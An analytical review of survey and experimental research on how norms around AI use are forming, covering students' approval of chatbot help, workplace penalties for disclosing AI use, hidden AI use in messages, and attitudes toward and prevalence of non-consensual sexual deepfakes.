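Pew's figures seem at first to show approval falling. In 2023 roughly 70 percent of teenagers said it was acceptable to use ChatGPT to research a new topic, and in 2024 the figure was 54 percent. The drop comes from a change in who was counted. The 2023 figure from Pew Research Center covers only teenagers who had heard of ChatGPT, while the 2024 figure covers all teenagers, including the 21 percent who had not. Dividing the 2024 figures by 0.79 puts both years on the same footing:

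| Of US teens who had heard of ChatGPT | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Had used it for schoolwork | 19% | 33% |
| Acceptable for researching new topics | about 70% | 68% |
| Acceptable for solving maths problems | 39% | 37% |
| Acceptable for writing essays | 20% | 23% |

Each survey included about a thousand such teenagers, so differences of two or three points could easily be chance. Use rose by nearly three quarters in a year, while approval hardly changed. For 2025, Pew published approval figures for parents but not for teenagers. Of the parents, 58 percent would be fine with their teen getting help with schoolwork from a chatbot.

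HEPI's series covers three years and asks about both use and approval. These are three of the uses on its lists:

| UK undergraduates, assessed work | Have done it: 2024, 2025, 2026 | Consider it acceptable: 2024, 2025, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have AI explain a concept | 36%, 58%, 61% | 66%, 63%, 58% |
| Edit AI-generated text and include it | 13%, 25%, 25% | 17%, 25%, 23% |
| Include AI-generated text directly | 3%, 8%, 12% | 3%, 6%, 15% |

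Students approved of using AI for explanations before most of them had done it. In 2024, two thirds considered this acceptable, while barely a third had tried it. Use then rose to about the level of approval, which fell slightly. This is the opposite of the order we would expect if students had inferred that AI was acceptable from seeing how common it was. Across all the uses listed, the average gap between approval and use shrank from 16 points to 6 and then to 4. Stephenson and Armstrong suggest that the gap reflects the usual delay in taking up a new technology.

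Pasting in AI-generated text is the exception. Very few students did it or approved of it in 2024. A year later, slightly more had done it than approved of it, though the difference was within the margin of error. Approval then rose from 6 to 15 percent. Each survey had about 1,050 students, so the rise is almost seven times its standard error and chance can't explain it. Behaviour moved first and approval followed, as the "common is moral" heuristic predicts.

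Even so, students may have been responding to their universities rather than to one another. HEPI asked which uses students would "typically consider an acceptable use of generative AI for assessed work". Some will have given their own moral view and others their university's rules. Those rules were changing. Some courses now set assignments that require AI, and the share of students who felt their institution encouraged them to use it rose from 28 to 36 percent in a year. HEPI also polls new students each time, and recent arrivals are more likely to have used AI at school, so approval could rise even if no student changed their mind.

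The decline for explanations is less certain because it is just over twice its standard error, and HEPI had lengthened the list of options, which may have led people to tick fewer of the older ones.

Even as use has risen, most students still distinguish between getting help and having the work done for them. The distinction appears in the Stanford surveys, in the gap Pew found between research and essays, and in interviews with high school students at the University of Chicago. UChicago Computer Science reports that one of those students said an answer shouldn't count if you can't explain how you got it. Pope found that many students see asking AI as no different from asking a parent or calling a tutor. As with Napster, they seem to have applied an existing norm, much older than chatbots, to a new tool. The norm is easy to stretch because a chatbot will explain a method and supply the finished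 answer in the same reply. In a survey by Common Sense Media, an advocacy and research group, 63 percent of teenagers who used AI for schoolwork had got an answer from it and 77 percent had used it for help without getting one, so many had done both.

### What students think their classmates do

In the Pew survey of late 2025, 59 percent of teenagers said students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often, and 14 percent said rarely or never. The rest were unsure or were not asked because they were homeschooled or had never heard of chatbots. Among those who had used chatbots for their own schoolwork, 76 percent thought such cheating happened regularly. They may know more about it, or may prefer to think that other students do the same as them.

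This figure can't show whether teenagers exaggerate, because Pew asked how often cheating happens at a school, not how many students do it. In a school of a thousand, a hundred students who each cheat once a month would produce several cases every school day, and a classmate could correctly say that cheating happens somewhat often. Michael Robb, head of research at Common Sense Media, told Education Week (2026) that teachers and students struggle to tell where appropriate use ends and cheating begins, so two teenagers at the same school might not be counting the same acts.

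Whether students overestimate or underestimate how many of their peers use AI depends heavily on what counts as use. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, a survey at Middlebury College, students guessed that 64.5 percent of their peers regularly used AI. Among the 634 students whose answers it analyses, 82.7 percent had used AI at all during the semester, 59 percent used it at least a few times a month, and about 37 percent at least a few times a week. The guess was 18 points too low if any use counts, but almost 28 points too high if only weekly use counts, which is arguably closer to "regularly".

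The same thing happens in *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025), a study of computing and engineering students.

| Survey | What students thought of their peers | Share who used AI, counting any use | Share who used AI, counting frequent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury College | 64.5% use it regularly (average guess) | 82.7% | 37% |
| Computing and engineering homework | At least half use it (85% said so) | 75% | 32% |

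In the second survey, only half of the students estimated that three quarters or more of their peers used AI, and the study concludes that students underestimate their peers' use. This conclusion depends on counting occasional users. If only moderate or frequent users count, the true share is 32 percent, and 85 percent of the students guessed too high.

*Insights from Social Shaping Theory* (2024) avoids this problem because the same 148 students in a programming course rated both their own use and their peers' use, and they rated their peers' use significantly higher. This is better evidence of overestimation, though the same gap would appear if students underreported their own use. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a comparison of computing students at several institutions, suspicion of classmates looks fairly well founded. Of the high school students, 80 percent believed that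 many or almost all of their classmates used AI in ways their instructors would not approve of, and three quarters of those students had done so themselves.

So we have no good basis for saying that students in general overestimate how many others use AI. In the toy model, *d* could be positive at one college and negative at another, even if every student surveyed told the truth.

Evidence on how much these beliefs affect behaviour is limited. Interviews from the programming course come closest to showing an effect. The instructors permitted AI, and some students who had been sceptical felt more comfortable using it as it became more visible among their peers. The interviews can't show how many of them would have become more comfortable anyway.

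When HEPI asked students what made them more likely to use AI, 47 percent chose improving the quality of their work, 45 percent chose saving time, and only 14 percent chose "because other students use AI". These answers suggest that convenience matters more than what other students do, though students may not notice how much others influence them, or may not like to say so. One student complained to HEPI that classmates were getting higher marks without doing their own work, and 19 percent said that unfairness to other students put them off using AI. Seeing others use AI can apparently make some people disapprove more strongly, reassure others, or push people to join a competition they dislike, as with the parents in the BFI experiment.

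None of the Stanford, Pew or HEPI results discussed here covers what students think most other students approve of. Without that information, nobody can tell whether many of these students privately disapprove of a practice they believe the others accept, which is known as pluralistic ignorance.

### What classroom rules change

A teacher who bans chatbots, or builds an assignment around them, gives students an institutional signal much closer to their daily lives than a Supreme Court ruling. Students get several of these signals a day, and they can conflict. UChicago Computer Science describes a high school where an English teacher was happy for students to brainstorm with ChatGPT, while a maths teacher two doors down called the same thing cheating. Students told Lee, Pope and Miles that rules seemed to change arbitrarily during the school day.

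Universities are somewhat clearer about their rules. In late 2024, 80 percent of UK undergraduates told HEPI that their institution's AI policy was clear. But a clear policy can still conflict with what staff do. One student said, "it's academic misconduct if you use it but lecturers tell us they use it." An educator quoted by Common Sense Media worries that younger students who see their parents and teachers using AI may conclude that it must be fine.

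Students at Middlebury said they would be 39 percentage points less likely to use AI under an explicit ban than under a policy of unrestricted use. Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson asked students in Norway about using ChatGPT under policies that permitted or banned it, and found that a ban widened the gap between men's and women's intended use. A rule may therefore change who uses AI as well as how many do, and leave the students who follow it at a disadvantage.

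Both studies asked about imagined policies, and few people will tell their own college that they plan to ignore its rules. Students taking the ALEKS placement tests stopped speeding through word problems when somebody was watching, which is a reason to treat these answers with some caution. Some students would follow a rule because they accept it and others because they fear getting caught, so a drop in intended use doesn't mean that students have come to disapprove. To separate these motives, researchers would need an experiment in which they also asked students what they thought of a classmate who broke the rule.

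Bans also seem to be losing influence. The share of UK undergraduates who said they were put off using AI because their institution discouraged or banned it fell from 31 percent in the 2025 report to 21 percent in the 2026 report. Fewer institutions may have bans, or fewer students may take them seriously. The risk of being accused of cheating remained the most common deterrent, though the share of students who cited it fell from 53 to 42 percent.

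That fear also affects students who follow the rules. Students told HEPI that they avoided certain words in essays they had written themselves, in case a detector flagged their work. Lee, Pope and Miles heard of students who were falsely accused over work they had written themselves, and who then began running their writing through AI to avoid another accusation. Enforcement meant to discourage AI use gave these students a new reason to use it. They also learned that doing their own work did not protect them, which is unlikely to build support for the rules.

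The Laguna Beach school district in California concluded that its AI policies had created a culture of suspicion, in which teachers tried to catch cheats and students felt guilty about using AI at all. Working with Stanford researchers, the district built a Google Docs add-on in which students state how and how much they used AI on an assignment. Toppo reports that surveys suggest students mostly fill it in honestly. If teachers shared the totals with their classes, students could estimate more accurately how much their classmates use AI. They might also take the form as a sign that teachers expect some use of AI on every assignment.

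## AI-written messages and work

The students in Laguna Beach have a form for declaring their AI use, but most adults who get a chatbot to polish an apology or draft a report decide for themselves whether to mention it. Experiments suggest they do better by not mentioning it. AI use spread quickly anyway, and *Blissful (A)Ignorance* cites a national survey in which about 39 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by August 2024. In most of the experiments on messages and office work, people still thought less of those who used AI, which suggests that they don't approve of a practice just because it becomes common.

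### Expectations from before ChatGPT

Purcell and colleagues asked separately what people found acceptable and what they expected others to do. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports that they collected their data in 2021 and 2022, largely before ChatGPT. In the first study, 477 people in the UK rated how acceptable it was to use tools that alter text, voices or video, both openly and secretly, and how likely they and others were to use each tool. In the second, each of 765 Americans considered either open or secret use, and either their own use or other people's.

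| Average rating | UK (1 to 5) | US (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable if open | 3.41 | 56.9 |
| Acceptable if secret | 2.72 | 53.6 |
| I am likely to use it | 2.80 | 40.4 |
| Others are likely to use it | 3.73 | 71.4 |

In both countries, people expected others to use the tools much more than they would themselves. Purcell and colleagues call this an overestimate, but they did not measure anyone's actual use. It is also easier to say yes to the question about others, because somebody is bound to use a tool that improves their appearance on a video call, even if most people never do.

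British respondents rated open and secret AI use side by side and clearly objected to secrecy. Americans each saw only one version and rated the two almost the same, and the small difference could be due to chance. People may dislike secret AI use when someone draws their attention to the secrecy, but not think about it otherwise.

### Inspiration or outsourcing

People also judge their own AI use more leniently than other people's. In nine studies with 4,498 participants, *Acceptability lies in the eye of the beholder* (Celiktutan, Klesse and Tuk, 2024) found that people took credit for more of the work they produced with ChatGPT than they gave others credit for. They assumed that they used it mainly for inspiration while others used it to outsource the work, so they found their own use more acceptable.

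This double standard could persist no matter how common AI becomes. A manager who asks a chatbot for ideas every morning can still look down on a colleague who uses the same chatbot, because the manager sees the two uses as different.

The Americans in Purcell's study, by contrast, rated other people's use as slightly more acceptable than their own (57.6 versus 52.9). One possible reason is that Purcell and colleagues showed them exactly what each tool did. Someone who hears only that a colleague "used ChatGPT" has to guess how, and may assume a less acceptable use.

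If so, people would lose less by describing how they used AI than by saying only that they used it. Some respondents quoted in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would prefer to describe their use. One was willing to mention AI "if I clarified the limited extent to which it was used", and others feared that a plain label would make people think they had done no work.

### The penalty at work

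Employees who use AI expect others to think less of them, and they are right. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) tested both the expectation and its accuracy in four experiments with 4,439 participants, which *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes. In the first, 497 people imagined using either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard tool for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to find them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to say how they had done the task.

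Another 1,215 people rated fictional employees who had help from AI, from a colleague or from no one. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than the other two groups, regardless of the employee's age, gender or occupation.

The disapproval the first group feared is a perceived injunctive norm, and the ratings come close to measuring the actual norm. The two agree, at least in direction. At Princeton, by contrast, students misjudged one another's views on drinking and could relax once they discussed them. Employees who discussed AI use might find that their colleagues really did think less of them for it.

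In the third experiment, Reif and colleagues had 1,718 people act as hiring managers and told them their pay would depend on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who never used AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. In the fourth, the penalty remained for tasks such as taking notes by hand but disappeared for digital tasks such as sending personalised emails, for which AI users seemed slightly better suited. All these ratings were first impressions of strangers, and Reif suspects the penalty would be weaker for a colleague with a long record of hard work.

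People also act on this fear when doing real work. In an experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI when a human resources manager could see how much they used it. Some of them later ranked 20 other workers and earned more if they correctly predicted who would do best in a second job. They gave the most weight to accuracy in the first job, but they also favored workers who had relied less on AI, even though they had been under the same scrutiny themselves. A worker who relied less on AI could rank above one who was ten percentage points more accurate.

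People can give a low rating without disapproving of AI use. An employer learns less about how well an applicant writes from a cover letter written by AI, so even an employer with no objection to AI could give the applicant less credit for it. Participants in Reif's experiments chose both "lazy" and "less competent", and "lazy" sounds more like a moral judgement.

### What readers assume when nobody mentions AI

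In most of these experiments, the researchers told participants which people had used AI. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* examined what happens when nobody tells them. In November 2024, Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar showed each of 647 Americans one of four emails written by ChatGPT: a friend's thank-you note, a nanny's application, a cover letter or a colleague's feedback. They told one group that the sender had written the email unaided, another that a chatbot had written all of it, and a third that it could be either. They told the fourth group nothing about how the email was written.

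Zhu and Molnar combined participants' ratings of the sender on ten traits, such as sincerity and skill, into a standardised score. The sender scored 0.39 when participants believed a person had written the email and −0.94 when they knew a chatbot had. The score was 0.43 when participants had no information about who wrote it, so these readers apparently never considered that AI might be involved.

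The group that knew it could be either gave a score of 0.13. If those readers simply averaged the two possibilities, weighting each by how likely they thought it was, the probability they gave to AI, *p*, follows from

0.13 = *p* × (−0.94) + (1 − *p*) × 0.39,

which makes *p* about 0.19. Zhu and Molnar consider this naive, because 45.7 percent of the same participants said they had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the past two weeks. But having done so once in two weeks is very different from doing it for every message. On average, participants had used a chatbot for messages on 2.25 of the 14 days, or 16 percent of days, and presumably not for everything they sent on those days. For an ordinary message, then, 19 percent may be too high. For a cover letter it could well be too low.

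Their conclusion that people underestimate how many others use AI for messages is also doubtful. Participants guessed that 42.4 percent of Americans had ever done so, and Zhu and Molnar compared this with the 45.7 percent of participants who had done so in the past two weeks. But the participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take surveys, and 72 percent of them had used a chatbot in those two weeks, while only 39 percent of working-age Americans were using generative AI that August. If chatbot users nationwide were as likely as those participants to write messages with AI, the national share would be about 25 percent (0.457 / 0.72 × 39). The share who had ever done so must be higher, but the guess of 42.4 percent could still be too high.

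Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 new participants and different messages, including a dating profile and a text apologising for a cancelled dinner. They got the same result (Dolan, 2026, *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages*). Participants who often used AI for their own messages were no more suspicious than the rest. People who use AI for their messages can therefore seem more polished at little risk unless they admit it, and Molnar sees no reason why they would.

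### When AI is the usual practice

An employee in a firm where everyone uses AI might be expected to feel comfortable using it too. In the consulting-firm experiment by Kornowicz and colleagues, with 245 participants, such employees felt only somewhat better about it. These are the average levels of regret after disappointing the client, on a scale from 1 to 5, combining the groups who saw colleagues and those who saw a manager set the example:

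| What the employee did | Firm where asking an analyst is usual | Firm where using AI is usual |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 4.32 | 3.90 |
| Asked an analyst | 3.19 | 3.25 |

Using AI added 1.13 points of regret in the first firm and 0.65 in the second, where everyone else used AI, so more than half of the extra regret remained. In earlier experiments by Bogard and Shu, the effect reversed completely, and people preferred AI once it was the norm. Those experiments concerned medical decisions and sports bets, and some measured regret with a single question.

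Participants did not choose between AI and the analyst themselves, because the choice was part of the story. The experiment therefore measures how people feel about following or breaking a norm after things go wrong. A norm could have more influence on what they do beforehand. Kornowicz and colleagues deliberately left out any sign of whether the firm approved of AI. Explicit approval from the manager might have reduced regret further.

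Some of the regret may have remained because people who used AI had no other person to blame, even if using it was a shared habit. When people explained their regret, those who had asked the analyst could blame the analyst for the poor report. Those who had used AI were less able to blame the software, and more often said they had chosen it because it was quick and easy.

### How hiding AI use holds back a norm

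Employees who expect to be penalized for using AI have a good reason to hide it. Freelancers have an especially strong reason, because clients' public reviews affect whether they get more work, as *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) points out. Some of the office workers interviewed for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) worried about discussing AI use openly even though they could tell from experience that it was widespread.

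When many people hide their AI use, it can spread without looking common. In the toy model this makes *d* negative, so each new user does less to encourage the next. Readers who don't suspect hidden AI use in a good email will notice it in a clumsy one, so their idea of AI writing comes mostly from people who used it carelessly.

Secrecy can also make people keep fearing a penalty that no longer exists. Suppose that most people in an office become frequent AI users, who were more lenient in Reif's experiments. If they all hide their use, each will still expect the others to disapprove. That would be pluralistic ignorance, even though the fear was accurate at first. The office will also find it hard to agree on which uses are acceptable, since nobody wants to be the first to describe their own.

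People show the same reluctance in surveys. *If You're Very Clever* cites research in which people reported up to 40 percent less AI use for themselves than for others. As with students' estimates of their peers' use, people may be under-reporting their own use, exaggerating that of others, or both.

A list experiment, like the one on cheating among students in Vietnam, can separate how many people use AI from how many admit it. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,500 people on Prolific in July 2026 and asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study there. The other 1,996 answered through lists, so none of them had to admit it outright. If the lists point to a higher share than the direct question does, the difference is the share who won't admit it. The question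 covered any AI help, including help that a study allowed, so the design measures reluctance to admit use, not how many people broke a study's rules.

Under-reporting matters most when researchers compare one year with another. If people become less ashamed of using AI, more of them will admit to it, and surveys will record rising use even if actual use stays the same. A rise in admitted use could therefore partly reflect growing acceptance. To distinguish growing acceptance from growing use, researchers would have to repeat both the list experiment and the direct question.

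### Do penalties fade with familiarity?

The best evidence that the penalty for using AI can disappear comes from software engineers. In *Research: The hidden penalty of using AI at work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers to review identical code. The engineers rated the programmer 9 percent less competent when they believed the programmer had used AI, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the engineers worked for a large Chinese technology company where only 41 percent had adopted AI. The penalty was 0.46 standard deviations among reviewers who had not adopted AI and 0.02 among those who had.

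With those figures, the average penalty depends almost entirely on how many reviewers use AI. At 41 percent, it would be 0.59 × 0.46 + 0.41 × 0.02, or about 0.28, close to the reported 0.31. Butler and colleagues found that 97.8 percent of 447 Microsoft engineers used AI in late 2025, and at that share the penalty would be 0.03. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, randomly labeled to say whether the author had used AI and whether the author was junior or senior. The AI label had no detectable effect on how competent the engineers thought the author was. They did rate junior authors as less competent for the same code, so the experiment could detect bias.

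The calculation assumes that people become lenient when they start using AI. Lenient people may instead adopt AI first, while the rest keep their objections even after they adopt it. The Microsoft result is some evidence against this, because almost everyone there used AI, presumably including some who had been reluctant. But Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so its engineers may never have been typical. Some of them may also have overlooked the AI label. In the written feedback that Butler and colleagues checked, reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 reviews of code labelled as AI-assisted and in 7 of 236 reviews of other code.

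Other findings suggest that familiarity with AI isn't enough to make people accept its use. Schilke and Reimann ran thirteen experiments in which people trusted others less for disclosing AI use. Butler and colleagues recount that the penalty was smaller among people who liked technology but did not disappear. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated advertisements for fictional family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent. Younger people penalised these doctors more, although they would be expected to know AI better.

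The kind of task may explain much of the disagreement. A code reviewer mainly wants to know whether the code works, while someone reading an apology wants to know whether the sender is sorry, and the effort of writing it is part of the evidence. Readers in Zhu and Molnar's second experiment believed that AI users had put in less mental effort and that the text reflected their feelings less accurately, and these beliefs could explain the whole penalty. Research described in the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* also found that people criticise AI use much more for social tasks than for practical ones such as writing code. Familiarity with chatbots might not make people any more accepting of AI-written apologies, since users know how little effort it takes to get one.

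None of these studies asked comparable people the same questions before and after AI use became common, as a test of fading would require. Zhu and Molnar's two experiments come closest, but they were only seven months apart and used different messages. Purcell and colleagues surveyed people unusually early, so repeating their questions now would show whether people have become more accepting of the same tools. Their respondents who knew such tools better found them more acceptable, but people who already liked the idea may have been the first to try them.

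### Changing one's mind, case by case

Opinions about AI can soften within an hour, even when people hear nothing new about what others do. For *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 users of Mastodon or Bluesky, social networks that leave many decisions to users and volunteers. The press often describes these communities as simply opposed to AI. In early 2026, Bluesky's developers released Attie, an AI tool for building personal feeds, and it soon became the second-most-blocked account on the network.

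In the interviews, held between June and August 2026, participants thought aloud about seven possible uses of AI, such as correcting a post's grammar, generating a picture and summarising a feed. Almost no one supported or opposed all seven. One participant was happy for AI to shorten an announcement, but not a post in which someone had "poured out [their] heart". Several wanted people to disclose AI-generated pictures or text. In the workplace experiments, however, disclosing AI use put people at a disadvantage.

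Some participants became more accepting as they talked. One began with "AI bad!" and ended by saying that this view had definitely changed. Another had worried that summaries would separate writers from their readers, but realised that summaries could help explain why a topic was suddenly popular. Others only became clearer about what they already thought. Interviews with 20 volunteers can't show how common such changes are, and some people may have been agreeing with a friendly interviewer. Mahinpei and colleagues also did not observe users arguing with one another publicly online, where backing down is harder.

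If many users do hold such mixed views, they have few ways to find out on the network that others share them. Anyone on Bluesky could learn that thousands of people had blocked Attie, but only the interviewer heard a participant say that AI might be useful after all.

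## Sexual deepfake tools before 2026

A sexual deepfake is a synthetic sexual image or video of a real person, who has rarely agreed to it. It usually hurts someone, unlike most of the uses of AI that Mastodon and Bluesky users discussed in their interviews, such as correcting a post's grammar. Döring and Le (2026) point out that it can also have a second victim, the pornography performer whose body the maker used. Most people strongly oppose sexual deepfakes, which makes them a hard test of the idea that people come to approve of whatever a tool makes common.

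Several researchers say making sexual deepfakes has become "normalised" as the tools have become easier to use. Surveys of the general public give little support for this, but interviews suggest it may be true within some groups of friends.

### From a specialist skill to an app

People faked sexual pictures long before AI, first in darkrooms and later with programs such as Photoshop, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro recount in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2025). In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which AI had replaced the performers' faces with those of female celebrities. In February 2018 Reddit banned the communities that had formed around such videos, according to a news report listed in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). The website MrDeepfakes opened within about a week of the ban and became one of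 the largest places to share them.

Making these early videos took time and some technical skill. Developers have since built websites and apps that turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) cites investigations that found more than 100 such apps in Apple's and Google's app stores. It also reports that since 2023 nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have had cases of students using these tools on classmates.

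With open-weight image models, no company can refuse a request or ban a user, and people can modify the models and share the modified versions. Medeiros and colleagues examined 165 days of posts on one anonymous message board in 2025 and found 156 add-on files for depicting particular people, which together depict 141 female celebrities.

These models take more skill to use than an app, and forum members teach one another. Medeiros and colleagues linked 56 percent of the cases in which a newcomer began making images to members who shared guides and answered questions. Newcomers therefore learn from people who already treat it as a hobby, and may pick up their attitude too. Companies that host modified models can still make them harder to find, and Medeiros and colleagues cite one large repository's policy on real people's likenesses as evidence that this works.

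### What people think of sexual deepfakes

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 16,693 adults in the United States, Australia, Mexico, South Korea and six countries in continental Europe in May and June 2023. Only 28 percent of respondents knew even a little about deepfake pornography, so the researchers explained it before asking whether various acts should be a crime, on a scale from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). Respondents rated sharing a deepfake of an ordinary person 0.68 points higher than viewing one, and sharing a real intimate image without consent 0.27 points higher than sharing a fake.

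The researchers also asked how far respondents agreed that "people shouldn't get upset if someone creates a digitally altered video" of them without permission. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7, the average was between 1.4 and 1.8 in every country. The median was 1 everywhere, so at least half the respondents in each country strongly disagreed.

Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, asked 315 people in the United States to imagine that someone had made a deepfake of them. The scenarios varied in who made it, whether it showed dancing or a sexual act, and whether the maker shared it. For each one, the researchers asked, "Do you find this acceptable?" Respondents strongly opposed creating such content and opposed sharing it even more, but some were more accepting of people who looked for it. Those who found making deepfakes acceptable most often said they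 saw no harm in it.

In April 2025 the consultancy Crest Advisory surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales for the police's chief scientific adviser. *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 25 percent of respondents accepted or felt neutral about viewing, sharing, creating or selling sexual deepfakes made without consent, but 92 percent agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful.

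At least 17 percent of respondents called sexual deepfakes harmful but were still accepting or neutral, since 25 percent were accepting or neutral and at most 8 percent did not call them harmful. Some may have thought the harm too small to matter, as most respondents considered crimes such as phone theft more harmful. The 25 percent figure also combines moral and legal acceptability, so some respondents may have chosen the neutral answer because they didn't know the law. Paul, reporting for the radio station LBC, wrote that one in four people see nothing wrong with sharing such images, which counts neutral answers as approval.

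### Why the surveys don't show a trend

These surveys do not establish that near-universal condemnation in 2023 had weakened by 2025, because each used a different question. People can think something is wrong without wanting it to be a crime, and they may object more to a deepfake of themselves than to one of a stranger. The surveys also covered different places, and the 2023 survey did not include the United Kingdom.

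A fourth survey shows how much wording matters. Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *It's still abuse*, gave 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States short stories about sexual deepfakes. Respondents condemned the deepfakes strongly, but found those of celebrities less unacceptable than those of intimate partners. Respondents surveyed in 2023 had made almost no distinction between celebrities and ordinary people, with a gap of 0.03 points on the question about viewing. A story about a betrayed partner probably provokes a stronger reaction than a questionnaire item about "ordinary people", so the difference between the surveys doesn't mean that celebrities lost public sympathy.

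The surveys all measured personal attitudes, and none of their published results cover what respondents thought most other people approve of, so they can't reveal pluralistic ignorance. If each boy in a group chat is privately disgusted by a fake nude but laughs because the others seem amused, a survey of personal attitudes will record his disgust but not his belief that the others approve. This is a serious gap, because a teenager deciding whether to show friends a fake nude probably cares more about what those friends will think than about what the average adult in England and Wales thinks.

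### How many people make them

*Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 3.2 percent of the same 7,231 people said they had created, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake of another adult without consent. The figure was 6.1 percent in the United Kingdom, 3.5 percent in Australia and 2.6 percent in the United States. The simple average of these is 4.1 percent, but weighting the countries by population gives 3.2, so the researchers probably did that. RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* dates the project to 2024 and names Google as its funder.

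Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that 7 percent of respondents said they had been victims. Men were more than twice as likely as women to report this (10.2 versus 3.8 percent), although women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety. The higher figure for men is surprising because most sexual deepfake videos online show women. But people who had shared a deepfake were also more likely to say it showed a man (56 percent) than a woman (41 percent). Pranks among male friends and blackmail by strangers could account for many male victims while adding few deepfakes to public websites.

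Earlier surveys produced quite different figures:

| Survey | What it counted | Perpetrators | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, New Zealand and UK, 6,109 people (published 2022) | Any digitally altered sexual image | about 8% | over 14% |
| Ten countries, 16,693 people (2023) | Deepfake videos | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Australia, UK and US, 7,231 people (published 2026) | AI-made sexual images and videos | 3.2% | 7% |

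While the tools kept getting easier to use, the table's figures for this abuse fell sharply and then partly recovered, probably because the first survey counted images made without AI and the second left out still pictures. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) warn in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* that differences in wording and sampling make studies of this kind of abuse hard to compare.

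Comparing surveys within a single country avoids some of these problems. The share of Americans who admitted to such abuse was 2.6 percent in both the second and third surveys, even though the third also counted still pictures. In Australia the share rose from 2.4 to 3.5 percent. But in a sample of 1,600, 2.6 percent is only about 42 people, so a few careless or dishonest answers could hide a real change or create a false one.

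The British figure also looks high next to Crest's. According to Paul, fewer than one in 20 of Crest's respondents had ever made a deepfake of any kind, including harmless ones. Some of the 6.1 percent may have shared sexual deepfakes made by others, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Viewing sexual deepfakes is much more common than making them. Hedrih reports that 18 percent of respondents had deliberately looked at them (29 percent of men and 8 percent of women), most often out of curiosity. The researchers wrote of the "seeming normalization" of viewing. In a 2023 survey by Umbach and colleagues, about 6 percent of respondents said they had viewed sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and 3 percent said they had viewed those of ordinary people. But Umbach and colleagues asked only people who already knew something about deepfakes, so these figures can't be used to measure how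 much viewing has grown.

### "It was quite funny"

In June 2024, researchers interviewed ten perpetrators and fifteen victims in Australia. Flynn, Powell and colleagues report in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* that all ten perpetrators had both made and shared sexual deepfakes. Several said it was easy, and one was surprised, even scared, that it was "quite a simple task". Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse* says many perpetrators shifted blame from themselves to the tools in this way.

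Others said it was a joke. One man had made fake pictures and videos of male friends in sexual scenes with other men for their stag parties, and had some images printed on T-shirts. Another thought deepfakes did harm when people made them maliciously and passed them off as real, but not when they were clearly a joke. Two men had wanted revenge on former partners, and one of them called his videos "art". In the three-country survey, too, people who had shared sexual deepfakes most often said they did it for fun or as a joke, while those who had made them mostly said they were experimenting with the technology or showing off.

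Flynn and colleagues interpret many of these excuses as "techniques of neutralisation". The criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza used this term in 1957 for the ways people who accept a rule can still break it without feeling guilty, such as denying that anyone got hurt or blaming the victim. If this interpretation is right, the perpetrators needed excuses because they still believed that sexual deepfakes are wrong, and they had persuaded themselves that their own were an exception.

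Some groups, however, considered it acceptable to share such pictures. One man said his friends were in awe of his skill and nobody told him not to send the pictures, so "it was accepted behavior". Another belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and shared pictures from a woman's paid subscription account without her consent. A couple of members raised concerns, but the group decided the pictures were "fair game" because she had put them online herself.

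This shows how a group can come to see a practice as approved even though some of its members disapprove. A newcomer would have seen up to 20 people taking part and might never have heard the objections. But the only accounts of what the friends thought came from the perpetrators, who have good reason to remember approval, so the friends may have been less impressed than those accounts suggest.

### Do laws change behaviour or norms?

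By the end of 2023, four American states had laws specifically against deepfake pornography, South Korea banned it, and a new law in England and Wales covered sharing, or threatening to share, digitally altered intimate images. Most of the countries in the 2023 survey had no such law. The United States and Australia had the highest rates of admitted perpetration, while Belgium, which had no specific law, had the lowest, at 0.3 percent. Umbach and colleagues conclude that such laws are not enough to deter people. But lawmakers are more likely to act where a problem is already widespread, so the comparison can't show what the rates would have been without these laws.

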